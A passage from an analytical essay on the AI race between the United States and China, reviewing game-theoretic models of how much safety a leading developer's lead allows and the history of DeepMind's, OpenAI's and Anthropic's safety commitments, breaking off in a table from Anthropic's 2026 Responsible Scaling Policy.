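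Public excitement about chatbots therefore can't have caused the controls, but attention to AGI among a few well-placed people may have. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Transformer reports that the controls were partly a response to concern about AGI, and that several people who worked on them had spent time at a small group of research centres and government offices.

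ChatGPT changed how politicians talked about AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and finds a belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. It calls this belief "AI nationalism". Speakers at the hearings described China both as a competitor to beat and as an example of regulation to avoid. The publication Transformer says that key members of the Biden administration became more worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Axios reporters later recalled that in private conversations, everything senior administration officials said about AI came back to China.

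In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. The commission only advises Congress, and its recommendation committed no money.

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that American politicians compared to Sputnik. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had hamstrung American companies. But Trump rescinded the order on the day R1 came out, as his party had promised during the election campaign, so R1 only helped the administration defend a decision it had already made.

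The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the slogan "Winning the Race". The plan called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Department of Defense. But Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the administration also decided to resume the sale of certain Nvidia chips to China, to the dismay of Washington's national security experts. Several administration officials doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". To these officials, winning meant that the rest of the world would run on American technology.

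The military orders of 2025 were also fairly small. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) mentions Pentagon awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together these come to at most $800 million, about a sixteenth of the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. Private investors are paying for most of the work on AGI, unlike the Manhattan Project, which depended on government money from the start.

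Warnings about the dangers of AI have done little to reduce talk of winning. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. In September, shortly after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump announced, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These officials may still be willing to negotiate, however. The Wall Street Journal had reported in the spring that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks about AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

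### Who promotes the race

Companies have often told governments about an AI race before governments could see one. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

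In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors completed *When the chips are down*, a paper arguing that technology companies and investors have used the idea of a race with China to promote policies including export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of the four wrote the Transformer article, which draws on the paper.

Technology executives and investors have repeatedly invoked an AI race when trying to influence American policy. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr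 Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal, took out a full-page advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War".

When the Trump administration invited comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the competition to argue for looser copyright rules, among other things. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in Anthropic's and Google's submissions, though OpenAI was the most dramatic, warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the framing a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps from others.

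All this shows that companies gain from the story, but it is harder to show that they created it. China published a plan to lead in AI, and American officials had their own reasons to worry about a powerful rival. Companies also disagree about what winning requires. Anthropic wants strict controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Biden administration acted on views like Anthropic's, and the Trump administration has been closer to Nvidia's. Lobbying may therefore have had more effect on how the United States competes than on whether it sees China as a competitor.

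The paper's critics could also point out that one of its authors edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. However, the article discloses this and names Open Philanthropy among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, which would be unexpected in an article written to please a funder.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, which says the United States is in a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were advocating safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it describes the kind of effect to expect if talk of a race helps to create a race.

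### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China is certainly competing in AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a broad national effort that combines state-backed industrial policy, large technology companies and a large scientific workforce. The disagreement is about its purpose. A government that wants AI throughout its industry and military may have no plan to build a superintelligence before anyone else.

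China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is mainly about spreading AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which a country can benefit from without being the first to have them.

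How Beijing uses its resources is better evidence than what it says. According to Transformer, it has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that characterised the nuclear arms race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contains a passage saying that the only real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American.

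On the other side, the leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, but Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also notes that the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) for AI, and that the Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The bank could lend that money to chipmakers and robot factories without supporting AGI. The travel advice is more suggestive, because it implies that the government thinks these experts know something worth protecting.

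China's shortage of chips makes its intentions harder to judge. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would not make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money, to put everything into ever-larger models. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think AGI will need a body. Selling China more chips could bring it into the race if Beijing is holding back because it lacks the means to compete, but may change little if the reason is that it doesn't believe in superintelligence.

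The public evidence suggests that, as of late 2026, China's government wants to lead in AI but is not organising the country to reach superintelligence first. A small secret project is possible, but one large enough to overtake the American companies would be hard to hide.

China might still join the race after a convincing demonstration. In the summer of 1945, before the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin's bomb project was underfunded, and its scientific director had complained about it. An American analyst could have correctly reported then that the Soviet Union was not racing to build a bomb, but by the end of August it was.

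## How much safety a lead can buy

A rival that isn't racing today may start after a convincing demonstration, so a safety-minded leader needs to know how much caution its lead allows. Aschenbrenner says that two years is enough for a long pause and two months isn't, but he doesn't show how to work out either. Several researchers have tried to work this out with mathematical models. The models leave out most of the complexity of companies and governments, and nobody can measure some of the quantities in them. But they show what a careful leader's safety would depend on, including some surprising factors.

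### A race between two teams

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score finishes first.

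The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely. Enmity measures how bad the team thinks a rival's victory is, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

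A team gains one point by dropping all its precautions, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what the follower could gain that way. If full precautions would take ten months, we can think of this as a two-month lead.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the follower lets it win, the follower has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.25. But the follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which raises its expected value to almost 0.3. It would rather overtake, so the leader has to cut its precautions too.

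At a safety level of 0.4, the follower gets 0.2 by losing and slightly less by overtaking, so the leader can stop cutting safety. The risk of disaster is then 60%.

The general rule takes one more step. A follower that lets the leader win gets (1 − enmity) × the leader's safety. One that overtakes gets at most the leader's safety minus the lead. It therefore holds back when

*leader's safety − lead ≤ (1 − enmity) × leader's safety,*

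which simplifies to

*leader's safety ≤ lead ÷ enmity.*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same one. It implies these risks of disaster:

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
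|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So how much safety a lead of a given length allows depends on the enmity between the rivals and on how long full precautions take. A leader can be completely safe only if its lead is at least as long as that time multiplied by the enmity. Against a rival with an enmity of 1, a six-month lead would be just enough if full precautions took six months, and far too short if they took three years.

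### Whose enmity counts

Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same enmity. They mention in a footnote that it could differ between teams, but don't work out what would happen if it did. The following extension uses their payoffs but is not in their paper.

If the two teams' enmities differ, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the follower's enmity, because only the follower has to choose between losing and overtaking. The leader's own enmity makes no difference, since the leader always prefers to win. At the point where the follower stops trying to overtake, its precautions are weaker than the leader's, so if the follower won, the AI would be more dangerous and would belong to the leader's rival.

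A leader with an enmity of only 0.1 would be nearly as happy to see its rival succeed as to succeed itself. If its lead is 0.2 and the rival's enmity is 1, the risk of disaster is 80%. If the enmities are swapped, so that a hostile leader faces a tolerant follower, the risk falls to zero.

This is a problem for the case for a safety-minded leader. However much a leader cares about accidents, it has little room for precautions if its rival thinks the leader's victory would be a catastrophe. To take more, it has to convince the rival that losing would be tolerable. Yudkowsky made an early attempt at this when he proposed an AI that would produce the same world whoever built it, and Amodei's plan to share the benefits with other countries is another. Aschenbrenner would make China an offer only once the United States was clearly winning, so the offer might do little to reduce China's enmity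 while the race was close.

Bova and colleagues study one way for companies to lower enmity, a "windfall clause" in which every developer promises to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, a promise to give away half would cut the risk from 80% to 60% if the loser valued the donations as much as its own success. If the loser thought the donations were 40% as bad as a disaster, the risk would fall only to 68%.

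In Bova and colleagues' model, companies gain from joining in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. But the promise has to be credible, and they acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

A separate model of competition between states, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), also suggests that the follower's attitude matters. In the model, when competitors are only moderately adversarial, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. The paper doesn't find the same restraint among highly adversarial competitors.

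### When a disaster is less than certain

The percentages in *Racing to the Precipice* depend on an assumption that few people hold, that a team which takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose instead, in another case that isn't in the paper, that the risk without precautions is only 30% and falls steadily to zero as a team takes more of them.

With the lead still at 0.2 and the follower's enmity still at 0.5, the follower gets 0.5 by losing to a leader that takes every precaution. It does better by overtaking, because it can do so with a safety level just under 0.8, and its AI would still work about 94% of the time. The same is true at each lower level the leader might try, until the leader's safety falls to 0.2. The follower then can't overtake even if it drops all its precautions, but the risk that the leader's AI fails is 24%.

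The lead reduces the risk from 30% to 24%, a fifth of the reduction that full precautions would achieve. Moderate goodwill doesn't help, because the follower's enmity would have to fall below about 0.08 before the leader could reduce the risk further. When disaster is certain without precautions, the follower's fear holds it back, which gives the leader more room to take precautions. When the danger is smaller, the follower has less reason to hold back, and the leader can rely only on its head start.

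So people who think AI is only moderately dangerous should expect a lead to allow less caution, relative to what is possible, than people who think it is extremely dangerous. They may also care less, since 24% is much better than the 60% in the first calculation.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They considered teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

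Their formulas give the risks below if capability can fall anywhere, with equal likelihood, in a range twice as wide as the gain from dropping all precautions:

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. It probably wouldn't, and if the team would have won anyway, the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. With two teams, this is enough to make both fully careful.

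Once the teams know where they stand, those that are nearly level can see that a small cut in safety precautions would decide the race. Teams that are far apart feel less pressure to cut them, but this doesn't make them any safer, because they were already taking every precaution before they knew their positions.

Risk can be lower when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a range of capabilities half as wide, the risk is 42% if each team knows both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. A team that knows only that it is weak may take risks to beat a rival it wrongly assumes is strong.

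In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers were close to the state of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. Leading companies now sell their AI systems and publish test scores, so they know much more about one another. In the 2013 model, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

More competitors usually raise the risk too. With an enmity of 1 and all capabilities known, it goes from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

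### A leader that can pause

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once and don't see what their rivals chose until the race is over, whereas a real company can slow down, watch what its rivals do and speed up again.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capabilities, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a steady speed between the two and sets a threshold. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. If either firm goes above it, both face a risk of disaster, which may grow as the leading firm gets further above it.

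A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Until then, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows, though its own capability matters more. The firms care only about profit. A firm that also cared about harm to everyone else would be more willing to slow down.

In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the lagging firm races until it catches up. The leader may go some distance above the threshold, then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance at the speed of safety research.

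Models that are already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. If safety research is very far behind, the leader doesn't pause, because it would lose too much growth and still face the danger.

Whether firms race or slow down depends mainly on the hazard, the rate at which disasters happen while they race. When the hazard grows during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount. They compare this rate with the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down.

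Suppose each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *a*, each unit of its rival's progress lowers it at a rate *b*, and safety research moves at speed *g*. There are two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | What the firms do | Range if *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | 0.5 to 1 |
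| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless is not | Above 1 |

In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing its strategy alone. The lower cutoff is the extra growth the two firms would get if both raced instead of both pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, even firms that trusted each other completely would race. The upper cutoff is the growth one firm loses by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above it, the firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

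Between the cutoffs, the leader's best choice depends on what the rival will do next. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the values in the table and an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is on the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader races, its expected profits are worth 0.345 for each unit it earns now. If it slows to the speed of safety research and the rival keeps racing after catching up, they are worth 0.340. If the rival also slows to that speed after catching up, the same formulas give about 0.370.

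So a profit-seeking leader in this position will give up its lead if it expects the rival to slow down once they are level. Otherwise it will keep racing, however long its lead is.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms have less to gain by outrunning research that is nearly as fast as they are. With a constant hazard of 0.3 and the profits in the table, the firms can't pace permanently if safety research moves at half speed. If it moves at nine tenths of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium. This is a reason to value safety research even if a leader's competitors won't copy its caution.

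### When knowing about a rival helps

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress. A new model stays inside the firm for a fixed time, and rivals can't see it until its release. A firm that has promised to pace could race in secret during that time and build a lead that its rival would never close.

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing however short the delay is, and if the hazard is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay is. In between, there is a maximum delay, beyond which cheating is more profitable. With the profits in the table and a constant hazard, the formula gives a maximum of about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9.

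Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, track their internal research. Rivals would then discover cheating before it produced a large lead. However, racing remains an equilibrium whatever the length of the delay, so outside evaluation makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams are safer when they know less. The models differ in what a team can do with the knowledge. In the older model, a team learns its rival's capability, chooses once and can't respond to what the rival does. If it learns that the race is close, all it can do is cut its precautions. In the newer model, a firm can punish its rival for speeding up, but only if it can see this happening. Each firm holds back because it knows the other is watching and can start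 racing too.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that information about rivals has opposing effects. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but if they discover they are close, they have the reason to hurry that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

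It therefore matters what a safety-minded leader reveals and when. A surprise announcement that it is barely ahead of a hostile rival could make both less careful, while regular inspections under an agreement could make both more careful, even if the inspectors report the same test scores. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might keep their knowledge secret in some circumstances, but warned that secrecy could make it harder to build trust and reach an agreement.

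### One careful lab among three

Neither model quantifies the effect of one company slowing down while several others don't. Gan (2026) tries to calculate it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs start level, with equal computing power. Each chooses a fixed share of that power to devote to making its AI more capable, puts another 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

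A catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win the earlier it finishes. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Each lab has two reasons to go faster than would be best for the three together. It counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. It can also win the prize from its rivals, although the three can't all gain this way. Gan finds that a lab would accept another month of delay only if the delay reduced the danger by 33 times the amount that would justify it for the group.

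| What the labs do | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the pace that is best for all three | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| A common rule sets the best pace for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay them by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

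One lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule does. Part of this comes from its rivals slowing down a little, because each is now more likely to win the prize and has more to lose in a catastrophe. But they still finish about four years before the careful lab, whose chance of winning falls from one in three to about one in eighty under Gan's formula for the prize.

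These figures don't predict what would happen in a real takeoff. The 75% and the 18 months come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose or fitted the other inputs to illustrate the mechanism. For instance, he set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research.

The restrained lab also has no prior lead, which matters more for the argument about leaders. It is one of three equals, and it slows down for the whole takeoff whatever its rivals do. A lab that began a year ahead could slow down for several months and still finish first, and it might reduce the risk more than the restrained lab does. Gan notes that a lead rivals can observe could change his results. The 57% is therefore evidence against expecting much from one careful company in a close race, but only weak evidence about a company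 that is far ahead.

The benefit of the common rule also depends on the danger. If the risk with all three racing is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing lab then demands a reduction in danger about 7 times as large as the group would, instead of 33 times. Gan gives no figure for one restrained lab in this case, so it may not still achieve a quarter of the gain.

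The model also gives reason to doubt that safety research alone will solve the problem. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk in a race would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further, but the labs respond by speeding up, raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. They also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the improvement. For the same reason, Gan argues that a White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

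A safety-minded leader that shares its discoveries could still make everyone safer. But its rivals would offset some of that benefit by racing faster, unless the leader could persuade them not to.

### Whether openness slows the race

Labs that race because each hopes to get ahead might stop if none of them could. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All three labs then work from the same frontier, so a discovery helps them equally and doesn't improve the discoverer's odds of winning the prize. Because each lab's research also moves everyone forward, each has to take account of all the danger it adds. In the model, the labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone forcing them to.

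Bostrom was more worried about openness. In *Strategic implications of openness in ai development* (Bostrom, 2017), he argued that publishing source code, scientific findings and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then have to forgo any safety method that delayed its AI or limited its performance.

Bostrom and Gan describe different degrees of openness. Bostrom's competitors are closer together, but one of them can still win by moving slightly faster. In Gan's ideal case, they are exactly level and have to stay that way. Partial openness can reduce a leader's margin without removing anyone's reason to hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, for example, halving a lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the risk from 80% to 90% when enmity is 1. Gan's result would apply only if no lab could turn an advantage into a victory.

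Real companies are much closer to Bostrom's case. Gan points out that a lab gains a head start if it publishes late, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read whatever the labs published. Chinese developers that let anyone download their finished models aren't necessarily sharing each discovery as they make it. Their openness helps competitors catch up, but the developers can still try to get ahead.

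Bostrom thought it plausible that openness about safety measures and goals would be good for people alive today and for future generations. Openness about goals could also reduce enmity if rivals liked those goals.

### An experiment with human players

All of these results come from models in which competitors calculate their interests perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They asked online participants to each play a company competing against one other company, and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

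In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. When the race ended, the player who was further ahead won 100 points, but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

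The main predictions, registered before the experiment, failed. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, to predict who would choose Unsafe, but it did not.

The strongest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people copied their opponents. When a player had chosen Safe and the two were level, an Unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next round.

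Players also seemed to choose Unsafe less often when they were ahead and more often when they were behind. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. But the evidence is weak. The effect was barely significant in a model that accounted for what the player did in the first round (p = 0.048) and wasn't significant in one that didn't (p = 0.113). The estimates also suggest that among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were further ahead were no less likely to choose Unsafe again.

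The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and a search like this can turn up patterns that are due to chance. They also warn that their results don't show that one player's choice caused the other's.

The rules of the game may also explain why players who were behind took more risks. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for Unsafe development without danger, whether or not they feared falling behind. In a real race to AGI, a disaster at any laboratory might harm all of them. That shared danger gives followers in the other models a reason to hold back, but the experiment did not include it.

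## What safety-minded developers did once they led

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic provide better evidence of how a company behaves with billions of dollars at stake than volunteers playing an online game for points. The founders of all three companies said they took the dangers of AGI seriously and made promises about how they would behave. Each company has since been at or near the front of the field.

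### Why the founders started their companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told an interviewer the next year that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Some of their early funding came from people who shared this worry. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) reports that Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, was a donor to the Singularity Institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at an institute event. Google bought the company in 2014.

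Google's ownership of DeepMind became the main reason for starting OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it with many others.

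A month later, Altman suggested that the mission should be to "create the first general AI" and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". So the founders meant to be first from the start. Altman also suggested delaying a public letter about regulation until the laboratory had started.

Musk told a jury in 2026 that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, one of Google's founders, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI, so he had a reason to stress its original purpose, but he expressed the same fear of Google in emails from the time. In 2016 he worried that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware.

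The emails also show how quickly OpenAI began to race. On the day it launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to its staff, and he asked Musk to approve raises of $100,000 to $200,000 for everyone. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. Two months later, Musk told colleagues that they had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, a choice similar to the one made by American officials who overestimated the Soviet missile force.

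OpenAI's founders hoped that spreading AI widely would stop any one company from controlling it. In January 2016, someone warned Musk that giving the technology away might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

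Distrust of OpenAI, which was itself founded out of distrust of Google, helped produce two more competitors, Anthropic and xAI. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after trying to make it part of Tesla, a move he called the only path that could "hope to hold a candle to Google", according to Fortune (2024). Dario Amodei and his colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021 because they didn't think OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously enough. Musk later founded xAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman complained in court that Musk had tried to beat OpenAI down while starting a competitor.

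### How the newcomers changed the race

OpenAI had its greatest effect on the race when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had been reluctant to offer it to the public. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of the release. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to speed up its work.

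Anthropic may have contributed to the race even before it released a model. It was holding back its first Claude model, partly to avoid speeding the race up. But The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and soon afterwards told their staff to launch one within weeks. If the rumours influenced that decision, holding Claude back did not prevent the kind of rush it was meant to avoid.

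A safety-minded leader's releases can push competitors to move faster, and advocates of such a leader have to weigh that risk against the benefits. ChatGPT's effect on Google is fairly clear, since Google's managers reacted so soon after it came out. But another company with a finished chatbot would probably have released it eventually, so OpenAI may have brought chatbots forward by only a year or two.

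### Promises about who would be in control

DeepMind's founders wanted someone other than Google's executives to have a say over AGI. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the company, but never published its members' names. The founders also spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one. Google had enough money and computing power to make DeepMind a leader in AI, but DeepMind could no longer decide how to use that lead.

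OpenAI's founders tried to keep control by making the company a nonprofit. In November 2015 Altman planned to write into its bylaws that the board must consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI has published. The board removed Altman in November 2023, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. This suggests that a nonprofit board will struggle to stop a company whose employees and investors want to continue, though it didn't test the plan directly, because the board's complaint wasn't about a particular dangerous release.

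In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said this might apply, for example, if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a sincere promise like this to help the leader would mean the follower has almost no enmity, so the leader could take every precaution even with a tiny lead.

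But under its charter, OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was careful enough, shared its values and was close enough to AGI. A company in a race has a strong incentive to conclude that its rivals fail one of these tests. In November 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google, and had just cut its prices. The charter also doesn't specify whom OpenAI should assist when several companies are almost equally close to AGI.

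Anthropic's early caution about the frontier was less formal. Critics claim that its leaders let early staff and investors believe it would release only "second-best" models. If so, that policy has lapsed. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that its largest version beat competing models on most common tests. By November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 topped Artificial Analysis's index. Without a published promise, it is hard to say that Anthropic broke its word, but anyone who invested or took a job there because they expected it to stay slightly behind has reason to complain.

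### The pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made a much clearer promise. It tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. If Anthropic reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted by PC Gamer. The commitment did not depend on what competitors were doing.

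Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the company's precautions into those it plans to take whatever its rivals do and more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry. It "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", Anthropic wrote of the second group. An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations:

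| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
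| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

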